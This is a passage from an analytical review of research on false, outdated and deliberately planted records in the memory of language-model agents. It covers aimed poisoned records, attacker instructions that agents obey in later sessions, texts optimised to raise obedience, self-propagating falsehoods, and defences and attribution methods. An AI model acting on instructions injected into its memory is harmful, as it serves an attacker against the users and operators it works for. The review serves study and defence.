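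If a model favours what it read first, a false record in an agent's memory may continue to mislead it even after someone adds a true record to correct it. The experiments don't quite show this, because the models were told whether to report the first value or the latest, whereas an agent with two conflicting records has to work out which one is right.

### One outdated record in an agent's memory

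In a real memory store, a single outdated record can do far more damage than one would expect from Wang and Sun's curve. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents that had to act on what they remembered. For example, a customer and the agent might agree on a partial refund in one session, and in a later session the agent had to pay the right amount, which it could find only in its memory. In the hardest tasks, the fact changed once before the agent had to use it. Mishra and Mishra compared several kinds of memory, all with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent.

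| Kind of memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, fact never changed | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Similarity search, fact changed once | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| Facts that new values overwrite, changed once | 95% | 75% | 100% |
| Summary rewritten after each session, changed once | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The numbers are the percentage of tasks the agent completed correctly. With the similarity search, changing the fact once lowered this percentage by 20 to 65 percentage points. Mishra and Mishra attribute the drop to the search returning the old and new values together without indicating which is more recent. Wang and Sun's models did have access to the order of the values. An agent that read full transcripts of its earlier sessions in order correctly completed 95% to 100% of the tasks with a changed fact.

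The search usually found the right record. Across the three areas, the current value was in the agent's prompt in 55 tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number may be slightly higher than 30, because the automatic check sometimes missed a value that the agent had used in a different format.

These results also vary widely. When Mishra and Mishra repeated the tests with other models and random seeds, the similarity search succeeded on 30% to 95% of the tasks with changed facts, while the memories that overwrite or rewrite stayed at 70% or above. Combining the search with the fact store was worse than the fact store alone, because the search brought back the outdated values.

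Mishra and Mishra then deliberately corrupted the memory, but only in customer support. They added outdated records, contradictory records or distractors, at rates of 10% and 30%. Outdated records at the 30% rate lowered the combined memory's success by 25 points, the only drop that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The fact store's success fell by 20 points, but this drop was not significant after the correction. Contradictory records and distractors had small, non-significant effects.

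This is weak evidence that distractors are harmless. The published success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each condition had about 20 tasks, so the 25-point loss is about five tasks. A true loss of 10 points from distractors could easily go unnoticed. The contradictory records had no clear effect either, so the experiment can't show that false content is worse than irrelevant content.

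### False, missing and distracting records in the same system

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled comparison in *MemDoctor*, using an agent that remembers conversations that include images. They started with questions the agent answered correctly with clean memory, then made one change for each question and asked it again. They replaced the true value in a record with a plausible false one, deleted the fact, kept the needed record out of the prompt, or left the record in the prompt and added distractors.

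Most changes had a matching control. For an altered or deleted fact, the control only reordered the sentences of the same record.

| Change | Cases | Wrong afterwards | Wrong in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| False value in place of the true one | 133 | 45% | 2% |
| Fact deleted from the record | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| Needed record kept out of the prompt | 289 | 45% | No control |
| Two similar records added to the prompt | 320 | 8% | 8% |

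False values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, while deleting facts raised it by 25. A false value therefore adds roughly 18 points to the effect of losing the true one. When the agent answered wrongly after reading a false value, it cited the altered record as its evidence 97% of the time.

A false value raised failures by 68 points when no other record in memory supported the true answer, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported it. This makes overwriting old values risky. Although it protects an agent from outdated records, a false update can erase the one record that would have contradicted it.

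The 10-point increase looks small compared with the damage from Karunanidhi's three false exchanges per question. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time and note that they did not test the same false value in several records.

The distractors made no measurable difference, with a margin of about four points either way. Jiang and colleagues took the two records most similar to the question from just below the retrieval cutoff and added them to the prompt. In the control, they added the two least similar ones, which made it less neutral than the other controls. The comparison therefore shows only that similar distractors did no more harm than dissimilar ones, because there was no run without extra records. Two extra records of any kind may have raised the failure rate by a few points, since it was 8% in this control and 2% and 3% in the others, but the sets of questions differ.

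The distractors were also ordinary records from the same conversations, and the evidence always stayed in the prompt. The third row of the table shows what can happen when the evidence is missing from it.

Jiang and colleagues built MemDoctor to find and repair such errors. The model that wrote the memory checks each answer, works backwards through retrieval, updating and writing, and repairs the stage where a fact was lost. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.6%. The repairs corrected 94 wrong answers but made 44 right ones wrong. False values were the hardest errors to find. Unless told that its answer was wrong, the model detected no error in two thirds of those cases, because the altered record appeared to support the answer.

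### Look-alike text that says nothing

Deliberately planted text can resemble a genuine record more closely than any ordinary distractor. In *ER-MIA* (2026), Piehl, Xi and colleagues compared records aimed at a particular question with records written without knowledge of the questions. An aimed record restated the question and gave a made-up answer. The others were altered versions of genuine memories: some contradicted the original, some had the same words in random order, and some were misspelled noise that was still close to the original in the similarity search.

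Piehl and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, which scores how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The table gives the relative fall in F1 for two memory systems. The researchers tested the meaningless text only with the small Llama 3.2 model.

| Planted records | A-MEM, Llama 3.2 | Mem0, Llama 3.2 | A-MEM, GPT-oss-20B | Mem0, GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions, not aimed | 10.1% | 50.1% | 2.4% | 50.8% |
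| Misspelled noise, not aimed | 9.1% | 44.3% | – | – |
| Shuffled words, not aimed | 6.3% | 38.4% | – | – |
| One aimed record per question | 40.2% | 44.1% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Two aimed records per question | 46.8% | 53.0% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

In A-MEM, false records did far more damage when they were aimed at specific questions. With GPT-oss, contradictions written without a question in mind lowered the F1 score by 2.4%, while one aimed record per question lowered it by 48.4%. In Mem0, the two attacks did about equal damage. However, the unaimed attack apparently added at least one altered, false version of each genuine memory, whereas the aimed records made up only about a tenth of the memory. Each aimed record therefore probably did far more harm than each unaimed one in both systems.

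The meaningless text is the best evidence that irrelevant content can be nearly as harmful as false content. It lowered Mem0's score by 44.3%, while outright contradictions lowered it by 50.1%. For A-MEM, the drops were 9.1% and 10.1%. Most of the damage from the contradictions may therefore have had little to do with the false information in them.

One explanation is that near-copies crowd out genuine records. If every genuine record has a near-copy, only about five of the ten retrieved records may be genuine. Retrieving more should then restore some of the lost accuracy. When Piehl and colleagues tried this with contradictions in Mem0, F1 fell from 11.3 with ten records to 11.2 with twenty and 10.4 with thirty, although retrieving more records raised the score when the memory was clean. They didn't repeat the test with noise, so crowding could still explain the result with noise. The planted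 text may also have corrupted genuine records while Mem0 was extracting and merging facts.

The F1 scores started low, at 23.6 out of 100 for Mem0 with Llama 3.2. A small model that scores poorly even with clean memory may be unusually sensitive to noise, and F1 also falls when an answer is right but worded differently than the reference answer. Tests with a stronger model are needed to confirm the size of the noise effect.

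### When irrelevant records lower accuracy

A single irrelevant statement usually does much less harm than a false one. In Fastowski and Kasneci's trivia test, one false sentence reduced GPT-4o's accuracy more than twice as much as one unrelated sentence did, and Llama-2-13B's nearly five times as much. Irrelevant records are a problem mainly when there are many of them or they resemble the question.

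Records on other subjects rarely reach a prompt about Harlow's payment terms, however many there are. Notes on disputed Harlow invoices are more likely to reach it, even if none mentions the terms. Judging by Jiang and colleagues' results with distractors, these notes seem to do little harm as long as the prompt also contains the needed record.

The greater danger is that they push the needed record out. Suppose that the memory holds one true record of Harlow's terms and $r$ irrelevant notes that match the question equally well. If the assistant retrieves $k$ records, the chance that the true one is among them is

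$$\frac{k}{r+1},$$

provided that there are at least $k$ such records in total. For an assistant that retrieves five:

| Irrelevant notes that match equally well | Chance that the true record is retrieved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 24 | 20% |
| 49 | 10% |

In this example, the first four notes do no harm, but the next five halve the chance of finding the answer. When Jiang and colleagues kept needed records out of the prompt, the agent answered wrongly 45% of the time. If the same rate applied here, nine notes would lead to errors in about 22% of answers and 49 notes in about 40%, even though none of the notes is false. The real error rates could be lower, because the true record may match the question better than the notes do, or higher, because Jiang and colleagues' agent could sometimes find the answer elsewhere.

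An assistant that finds no payment terms can say so, whereas one that finds a false or outdated record can use it to give a wrong answer. An accuracy test may count both as failures, but the user is more likely to notice a missing answer than a wrong one.

Retrieving more records makes displacement less likely but adds more irrelevant text to the prompt. In Piehl and colleagues' tests with clean memory, F1 rose from 23.6 with ten records to 26.1 with twenty, then fell to 25.6 with thirty. Karunanidhi's agent also did worse with longer lists on questions that combine several sessions. Irrelevant records are especially likely to affect such questions because the model has to decide whether each record belongs in the answer.

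Longer records can also lower accuracy. Wang and Sun kept the number of updates at 20 and made each value longer by joining words together. With ten words per value instead of one, every model they tested fell below 40% accuracy. The long values were all old or current answers to the question, so the test measured the effect of lengthy outdated text. Nobody has run the same test with text on unrelated subjects.

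## Misleading memories over several rounds and later sessions

Most of the experiments so far tested an agent once, soon after false or outdated records entered its memory. In real use, an agent keeps writing to memory, so the damage could grow as it stores its own mistakes or fade as newer records displace the bad ones. Four studies from 2026 followed agents for longer, over three rounds, the steps of one task, or as many as 60 sessions. They planted bad advice, false policies or instructions, so their percentages don't directly measure how much answer accuracy fell.

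### Three rounds with sound and misleading memories

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, studied what they call memory misevolution, in which an agent's behaviour drifts as misleading information builds up in its memory. Their benchmark has 108 cases that ask for advice across seven fields, including health, finance and customer service. Each case starts with five records, two sound and three misleading.

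A misleading record is mostly accurate but leaves out a condition or an exception. In one case, a user has signed for a parcel, found an accessory missing and wants to know what refund to request. The three misleading records all support a full refund, while the two sound ones describe customers who got a partial refund or a replacement part. The sound records don't contradict the misleading ones and contain no warning about the risk, so the agent can't find the mistake just by comparing records and has to rely on what it already knows.

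Every case runs for three rounds, each with a new question on the same theme. After each round, the agent's answer is added to the memory store. In a second version, a language model also plays a biased user who complains about cautious answers and praises risky ones, and these reactions are stored too.

Another 83 cases involve tools such as email or a shopping site. In these cases, the misleading records are logs of earlier tasks in which the agent handled noisy tool results carelessly, for example by passing on private details a tool had returned.

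Xie and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was unsafe, and in the advice cases a failure to warn of the risk was enough. Averaging the published results over the nine models gives these shares of unsafe responses:

| Cases | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
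| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Tools, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tools, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

The paper concludes that contaminated memory is harmful from the start and that biased feedback makes the harm worse over time. Two of its overall averages don't match its results for each model. It reports 71.6% for round one with feedback, but the individual results average 75.4%, and the lower figure makes the later rise look steeper. It also reports 75.2% for round two without feedback, where the individual results average 79.6%.

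The rise means less once one looks at the runs without memory. Three of the models also answered the advice questions with no memory at all. These are their averages:

| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.1% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
| Memory, no feedback | 78.8% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Memory, biased feedback | 78.8% | 85.7% | 86.3% |

An agent without memory can't carry anything over between rounds, so its jump from 40.1% to 55.0% must mean that the questions in round two were harder. The harm from memory is the gap between the rows with and without memory. Without feedback, that gap was 39 points in round one, 21 in round two and 24 in round three. With feedback, it was 39, 31 and 35. On average, then, the harm didn't grow. It did grow for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 39 points to 59 with feedback. The other two models, both versions of Qwen3, had less room for growth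 because they already gave unsafe advice so often.

In the tool cases, memory made almost no difference. Without memory, the two Qwen3 models acted unsafely about 78% of the time in round one and 89% in round three, and the rates with memory were roughly the same. The grading may be part of the reason, since the judge had instructions to mark uncertain runs as unsafe.

Three rounds of this kind also change the share of misleading records very little. At the start, three of the five records (60%) are misleading. If the agent gives bad advice in both of the first two rounds and stores it, five of the seven records (71%) are misleading by round three. A test that began with one misleading record among many sound ones would leave more room for damage to build up.

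### Warnings and a tool for correcting memory

Xie and colleagues tried two defences. One was a prompt that told the agent not to follow errors or unsafe advice in its memories. The other gave the agent a tool for rewriting any record it considered misleading, so that the correction would carry over into later rounds. In the advice cases, agents with this tool could also search the web. By round three, the average shares of unsafe advice were:

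| Defence | No feedback | Biased feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 85.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 54.5% | 69.6% |
| Correction tool and web search | 35.4% | 49.9% |

It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from correcting memory. With the tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice on 14.0% of questions in round three, compared with 21.2% without memory. Repairing a bad memory can't by itself make an agent safer than having none, so the web search or the safety instructions probably also helped. In the tool cases, where agents could correct records but not search the web, unsafe behaviour in round three fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%. With the warning alone, it fell to 83.4%.

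Most models also became worse at spotting misleading records as the rounds went on. A defence that relies on the agent to clean its own memory may therefore become less effective as misleading records accumulate.

### The same memory shown early, late or at every step

In MemEvoBench, the questions change along with the memory. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, kept the task and the misleading memory fixed and varied only when the agent could see the memory. Their agents carried out tasks on websites, such as adding a product review. The misleading memory for that task contained instructions to start from the account dashboard and avoid the product page, where the correct route begins.

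The agent saw the memory only at the first step, at every step, or not until the third step. The memory was the same single text each time, so the comparison is about when and for how long the agent saw it, not the number of false records.

The main comparison used 77 tasks from WebArena, a public benchmark of website tasks. When the memory was visible at every step, all five models completed fewer tasks. The loss was 20.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, 14.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 9.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and 4.5 for Gemma-4-26B. For the two Qwen models, the published ratios between schedules allow rough estimates of the other losses:

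| Model | First step only | Every step | From the third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 points | 9 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 points | 21 points | 6 points |

Exposure at every step did the most harm, but the margin over first-step exposure is large only for Qwen3.5-27B ($p = 0.013$). The paper also highlights Gemma-4-26B, for which it reports that constant exposure multiplied the early loss by 4.8. Since the total loss was 4.5 points, the early loss would have been less than one point, and the paper's own rule is to ignore such ratios when the early loss is below two points. The researchers also chose the 77 tasks because memory changed the outcome for one of the Qwen models, which inflates all of these losses.

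Showing the agent a misleading memory at the first step did somewhat more harm than showing it later, even though the memory was no longer in the prompt by the second step. By then the agent was on the wrong page and continued from there. A memory that appears at the third step also has fewer steps left to influence, since the median task had about seven.

Chen and colleagues argue that the damage grows with the length of the task. On a set of tasks with a median of three steps, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 3.9. But Qwen3.5-27B lost about as much on tasks of about seven steps (20.8 points) as on tasks of about 15 (21.2 points). The results suggest that a task needs a few steps before a mistake matters, but they don't show the damage increasing steadily after that.

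The "trap" in the title is a pattern across models. At the first step, all five followed the misleading memory at a similar rate, in 63% to 72% of the tasks. When they followed it, they succeeded 17% to 31% of the time, compared with 23% to 49% on the same tasks without memory. The success rate of the most capable model on those tasks, Qwen3.5-27B, fell by 25.5 percentage points, while that of the least capable fell by 2.1. This is partly because an agent that rarely succeeds has a success rate that can't fall far. Still, the better models in this group were no less likely to follow bad advice, which matters for anyone who expects a better model to solve the problem. All five are small or fast models, however, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

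### How often agents recover

An agent that has taken a wrong turn can still notice and go back. Chen and colleagues counted a recovery when an agent that had left its no-memory route later rejoined it. These are the rates on WebArena:

| Model | Memory at the first step only | Memory at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25.7% | 32.4% |
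| Gemma-4-26B | 33.8% | 31.4% |

Keeping the misleading memory present throughout roughly halved the Qwen models' chance of recovery. The Gemma models still recovered about a third of the time under the same condition, so the effect does not hold for every model.

The researchers also built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 longer tasks in which following advice in the misleading memory means taking a tempting shortcut that leads to failure. With the memory always visible, three models returned to the route they had taken without memory in 45% to 61% of these tasks. They completed only 1.3% of the tasks, down from between 10.8% and 22.5% without memory. Agents often returned too late, when they may already have submitted the wrong form, for example. The no-memory route also failed most of the time, so returning to it is a weak sign of recovery. An agent that only answers questions can usually start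 afresh with the next one, unless it has stored its wrong answer.

Adding a warning to verify the memory before acting on it made the agent rely less on helpful memories as well as misleading ones. For Qwen3.5-27B, the warning recovered 17.2 of the 21.2 points lost to misleading memories, but it also removed 11.0 of the 30.7 points that helpful memories had added.

### Original records and copies

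The results above all come from single tasks. The most detailed evidence on later sessions comes from MemoryDojo, in which Yang and colleagues let agents work through 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Of these sequences, 93 stay within one area, such as banking or travel, and 31 mix four areas. The other 31 use the same mixed tasks but begin with about 50 sessions of ordinary chat. The poison is an instruction to do something for the attacker, such as sending money or recommending a certain hotel. It enters once, usually in the first session.

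A later session can retrieve the record that the agent wrote when it first read the poison, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. It can also retrieve a copy created later through propagation. For the sequences in one area, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the sessions that retrieved any poison divide as follows:

| Memory system | Only the original record | Only copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
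| A-MEM | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Memora | 62% | 7% | 31% |
| Letta | 77% | 2% | 21% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 1% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 82% | 5% | 13% |

Deleting the original record would help a great deal, because it accounts for most of the exposure. But the copies would remain, and in 18% to 40% of these sessions the agent retrieved at least one copy, with or without the original.

Yang and colleagues then had a second model rewrite the planted text several times to make it more effective. The share of poisoned retrievals that included a copy rose to between 37% and 63%. Agents using Letta did what the attacker wanted in 46% of later sessions, up from 15%, and those using A-MEM did so in 44%, up from 21%.

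The paper suggests that several poisoned records may reinforce one another by making the instruction look like an established practice. But obeying the instruction could also create more poisoned records. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of what it writes back, so the instruction is copied mainly when the agent repeats it or acts on it. Agents that obey more would therefore produce more copies, even if the copies had no influence on them.

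### Retrieved every time but seldom obeyed

A high retrieval rate doesn't guarantee a large effect. The clearest case is Letta, which keeps a block of "core" memory in every prompt and searches the rest. Yang and colleagues ran it with four models and the same rewritten attack texts:

| Model | Later sessions that retrieved poison | Later sessions in which the agent obeyed it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 15% |
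| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72% | 46% |

GLM's prompt contained the poisoned memory in every later session, and the model followed it in 15% of them. Luna followed it three times as often, although the memory appeared in its prompt less often. Ranking these set-ups by retrieval rate would therefore put the most affected one last.

This doesn't prove that Luna is the most susceptible of the four models, because the optimising model had refined the text against Luna, giving the attack an advantage against it. Each model also ran Letta's own memory processing, so the stored wording may have differed between models.

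### Whether a single injection fades

In the sequences that mix four areas, Yang and colleagues grouped the later sessions by how many sessions had passed since the injection. With four of the memory systems, agents obeyed the injection less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15%, probably because the poison remained in its core memory.

Letta was also the most sensitive to the timing of the poison. When the researchers planted it halfway through the one-area sequences instead of in the first session, the rate of obedience with Letta fell from 46% to 7%. With Mem0 it rose slightly, from 21% to 25%, and with the other three systems it fell moderately.

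The 50 sessions of earlier chat had a similar effect:

| Memory system | Retrieved poison: no earlier chat | Retrieved poison: after earlier chat | Obeyed: no earlier chat | Obeyed: after earlier chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

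The earlier chat, though unrelated to the tasks, cut retrieval of the instructions by about 40% or more in every system. In the Harlow example, adding unrelated records left the prompt unchanged. But an instruction meant to apply to many tasks matches each of them only loosely, so unrelated records can more easily outrank it. Unrelated records may therefore reduce retrieval of a simple false statement about one fact less than they did for these instructions, at least for questions about that fact.

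### A false policy after 5, 10 and 20 sessions

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found in *The Misattribution Gap* that the effect of a misleading document hardly faded. They uploaded a single document to a memory store shared by three agents that wrote business or medical reports together. It looked like an ordinary compliance policy, but it led the agents to include a customer or patient identifier that the rules prohibit. The store also held 90 genuine documents, and the agents' outputs went back into it after each session.

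The researchers tracked 14 such documents with four models, 56 combinations in all, and measured the results after 0, 5, 10 and 20 sessions. If $v(T)$ is the share of outputs that break the rule after $T$ sessions, their measure of remaining safety is

$$S(T) = \frac{1 - v(T)}{1 - v(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the share of safe outputs is the same as at the start. If half of the outputs were safe at the start, a value of 0.2 means that 10% are safe now.

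| Sessions | With the false policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.185 | about 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |

Agents can become less safe as they accumulate ordinary memories. To account for this, Ahad and colleagues divide the first column by the second, which gives 0.193 / 1.14, or about 0.17, after 20 sessions. The paper reports both 0.169 and 0.179, depending on how it averages the combinations. Its claim that the result is 5.6 times worse than ordinary drift comes from dividing 1 by 0.179. That figure is not a multiple of an ordinary decline, because agents without the false policy became slightly safer.

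The damage was complete by session five and stayed level until session 20. The researchers took no measurements between sessions 0 and 5, so it could have peaked in the first session. They had chosen the 14 documents partly because each already raised the share of rule-breaking outputs by at least 50 points at session 0. Across the wider set of 65 effective documents, the average increase at session 0 was 69 points with the main model. After 20 sessions, the average for the tracked combinations was 70. The two sets differ, but these numbers look more like an immediate jump than a gradual build-up.

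The formula is also undefined when every output breaks the rule at session 0, because it then divides by zero. This happened for about a third of the effective documents with the main model.

The count of violations is also uncertain. A plain search found the prohibited field in 19.5% of the outputs, but adding a judging model, Phi-4, raised the figure to 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many reports convey the identifier without naming the field. They may be right, but most of the measured harm then depends on how one model classified the reports.

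### Finding the responsible record

The title refers to what happens after someone notices the violations. The agents' logs contain a prohibited output but no security alert, so an investigator may blame the model and retrain it while the false policy stays in memory. To test this, Ahad and colleagues gave 64 such failures to three existing methods for finding causes in logs. One method, the only one mentioned in the abstract, wrongly attributed every failure to the model. Another attributed half to the model and half to memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous.

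Their own method ignores what the records say and tests what each one does:

1. Run the agents three times with the full memory. If the violation doesn't appear in at least two runs, stop, because there is no stable failure to explain.
2. Sort the records by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the most frequently retrieved record and run the agents three more times.
4. If the violation disappears, that record is responsible. If not, put the record back and remove the next one.

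The order saves time because a record that affects all three agents must be one they often retrieve. With 91 documents, a full search could take 276 runs.

The method found the planted document in 21 of 24 cases (87.5%). In the three missed cases, one model kept writing patient identifiers after the false policy was gone, apparently because its earlier reports had filled the store with clinical vocabulary. The method raised no false alarms in 14 clean cases, but with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The researchers tried six versions of the experiment, changing the number of trials and replacing one document, and reported the first that met all their criteria.

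A bigger weakness is that the method removes one record at a time. If four false records list Harlow's terms as 60 days, removing any one of them leaves three, and the answer stays wrong, so the method would identify none of the four as the cause. Copies made through propagation cause the same problem. Testing groups of records would solve this, but 20 suspect records can form more than a million groups. Removing all the records that make the same claim would take far fewer tests, if the investigator already knows which claim to suspect.

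Ahad and colleagues also tried to prevent the failure by attaching a permanent label to every uploaded document and deleting instructions about data fields from labelled documents at retrieval. In a demonstration with financial reports, this worked in all 24 cases. With medical reports, it worked in 14 of 31 cases and failed in the others for much the same reason that the search had failed there.

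### One injection or several

The four studies differ in how often misleading content enters and in what they count as a failure:

| Study | Misleading content from outside | What happens afterwards | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Three records before round one | The agent's answers join the store, with or without biased feedback | Unsafe advice or tool use |
| Chen and colleagues | One memory per task | The agent sees it once or repeatedly within the task | An uncompleted website task |
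| Yang and colleagues | One text in one session | Up to 59 more sessions | Obeying the attacker |
| Ahad and colleagues | One document | Up to 20 sessions, with outputs written back | A prohibited identifier in a report |

None of these studies adds a new false record from outside in every round, as the Harlow example does. The biased feedback in MemEvoBench comes closest because it adds misleading content after each answer, but that content responds to what the agent said rather than introducing a new falsehood. Yang and colleagues list multiple injections within one sequence as future work.

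Wrong answers to factual questions hardly feature either, apart from MemoryDojo's held-out questions about the earlier chat.

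## An agent that stores its own mistaken answers

An attacker doesn't have to inject a false record every round if the agent produces the extra ones itself. Suppose the purchasing assistant saves each answer it gives. Its memory holds one true record of Harlow's payment terms, 30 days, and an attacker plants one false record, 60 days. When a user asks when the invoice is due, the assistant retrieves both records, answers "60 days" and stores that answer. The next time someone asks, it retrieves two false records and one true one. The attacker has injected only one record, but the number of false records in memory grows every time the assistant repeats the mistake.

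Storing answers can also reduce the damage. Each correct answer adds a true record, so the false one becomes a smaller share of what the memory holds on the subject. Whether the damage grows therefore depends on how often the agent repeats a falsehood it has just read.

MemoryDojo's agents copied planted instructions in this way, and MemEvoBench's agents stored their own advice, but only for three rounds. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the loop for 150 rounds with a factual question.

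Each of their main runs concerns one figure for an invented company, so the models can't know the answer in advance. The false version differs from the true one by a single digit. The store starts with ten records of the figure, either one or nine of them false. In every round, the agent retrieves eight of the records at random, answers the question and adds its answer to the store. It never deletes anything, so the store grows to 160 records. Nobody injects anything after the start, and the prompt contains no warning about errors.

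For each answer, the researchers logged whether it was false and how many of the eight retrieved records were false. This gives the copy probability, which is the chance of a false answer for a given number of false records.

### The 1/k threshold

Let $f$ be the false share of the records on a subject, $k$ the number the agent retrieves at random, and $g$ the copy probability when exactly one of the $k$ is false. If $f$ is small, about $kf$ of the questions meet one false record, and very few meet more. New records are then false at a rate of about $kfg$. The false share grows if new records are false more often than the existing ones:

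$$kfg > f, \quad\text{which means}\quad g > \frac{1}{k}.$$

The share $f$ cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether 1% or 2% of the records are false. The rule is exact when only one of the $n$ records is false, because a random draw of $k$ records includes it with probability $k/n$, and $f = 1/n$.

If a model repeated one of its $k$ retrieved records at random, its copy probability would be exactly $1/k$, and the share of false records in memory would stay the same on average. A falsehood spreads when a single false record leads the model to a false answer with probability greater than $1/k$.

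If the assistant retrieves five records, the threshold is 0.2. Suppose its memory holds 100 records of Harlow's terms, two of them false, so that about 10% of questions meet a false one. With a copy probability of 0.3, about 3% of new answers are false. That is more than the 2% already in the store, so the share rises. With a copy probability of 0.1, only 1% of new answers are false, and the share falls. As the store grows from $n_0$ to $n$ records, the share changes by a factor of roughly $(n/n_0)^{kg-1}$, which gives these figures:

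| Records on the subject | False records, copy probability 0.3 | False records, copy probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| 400 | 16 (4%) | 4 (1%) |
| 1,600 | 128 (8%) | 8 (0.5%) |

The last row is only approximate for the higher copy probability, because by then the agent often retrieves two false records at once. Both changes are slow because each new answer makes up a smaller share of the store as it grows. The number of false records rises in both columns, so someone who counted only those would conclude that the second store was getting worse.

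Retrieving ten records instead of five halves the threshold to 0.1. But the copy probability would probably also fall, since a single false record would be retrieved with nine others, so the threshold alone doesn't show which setting is safer.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 36 real capitals from Wikidata, using another real capital as the false answer. Each run started with one false record in ten. They predicted that the share of false records would rise if the measured copy probability was above 1/8 and fall if it was below. The prediction was correct in 353 of 360 runs with real capitals and in 39 of 40 runs with invented facts.

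Always guessing the more common direction could also score well, so the significance of this result depends on how many runs moved in each direction. The researchers also measured the copy probabilities on the same runs whose direction they predicted. In a stricter check, using runs that started with nine false records, they measured copy probabilities on half of the invented facts and simulated the other half. The predictions were only about 15% less accurate than when they used the same facts for measurement and simulation.

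The models were less likely to copy a falsehood when they knew the correct answer, but they still copied some. When all eight retrieved records named the wrong capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. For invented facts, the rate was 100%.

### Mostly true or almost wholly false

The most surprising results come from stores that started with nine false records out of ten. Five open models, with between 8 and 27 billion parameters, each did 44 runs, and the 220 stores ended up like this:

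| False share after 150 rounds | Runs |
|---|---|
| About 31% or less | 39 |
| Between 31% and 51% | 8 |
| About 51% or more | 173 |

In the median run, 98.1% of the records in the store were false at the end. The highest possible share was 99.4%, because the one true record present at the start could not be removed. The average was 79.2%, but only 18 of the 220 runs ended within ten percentage points of it, so reporting only the average would suggest a partly contaminated store that few runs produced.

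Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of Gemma-3-27B. In the first round of each, seven of the eight retrieved records were false. In one run the model answered correctly anyway and went on to give 148 correct answers out of 150. In the other it repeated the falsehood and never gave a correct answer.

The paper calls a store "captured" when more than half of it is false at the end of a run. The "self-cleaning" in the title refers to four of the five models, which gave false answers at a rate slightly below the false share of their stores, so their stores should have become cleaner on average. Yet 68% to 82% of these models' runs ended in capture, as did all runs of the fifth model, Qwen3-8B.

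Part of the reason is that early answers have a larger effect on the store. Adding one correct answer to a store of ten lowers the false share from 90% to 82%, while adding one to a store of 150 lowers it by less than a percentage point. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of change after two rounds correctly predicted the outcome, and predictions made at round 30 were no better.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, was captured in all 20 of its runs. I wouldn't read this as a weakness of the model. If nine of ten records agree on a figure that the reader can't check, believing them is reasonable. The results from cleaner stores are more worrying. When the researchers varied the starting share with one model, capture was nearly as common from a store that was mostly true:

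| False share at the start | Runs that ended in capture |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 68% |

A captured store still contains the truth, even though the agent rarely gives the correct answer. In a separate test with stores that were 90% false, four models answered between 12.5% and 23.4% of questions correctly on a single try. With eight tries, each using a fresh random draw of records, they answered 62.5% to 75% of the questions correctly at least once. A low score on such a store therefore doesn't prove that the correct record is gone, though this doesn't help a user who asks once and can't tell which answer is right.

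### Early and late corrections

The timing of a correction matters because early answers matter so much. Chen and colleagues replaced some of the agent's answers with verified true ones at the start of a run, at even intervals or at the end. The stores started with nine false records, and without corrections 47% of the runs ended in capture.

| True records added | At the start | Spread evenly | At the end |
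|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Five early corrections prevented as many captures as 45 spread evenly, while 45 late corrections prevented none. This is largely because true records dilute the false ones more when the store is small. Adding 15 true records to the original ten lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Once the store has grown to 145 records and is still 90% false, adding 15 true records lowers the false share only to 82%.

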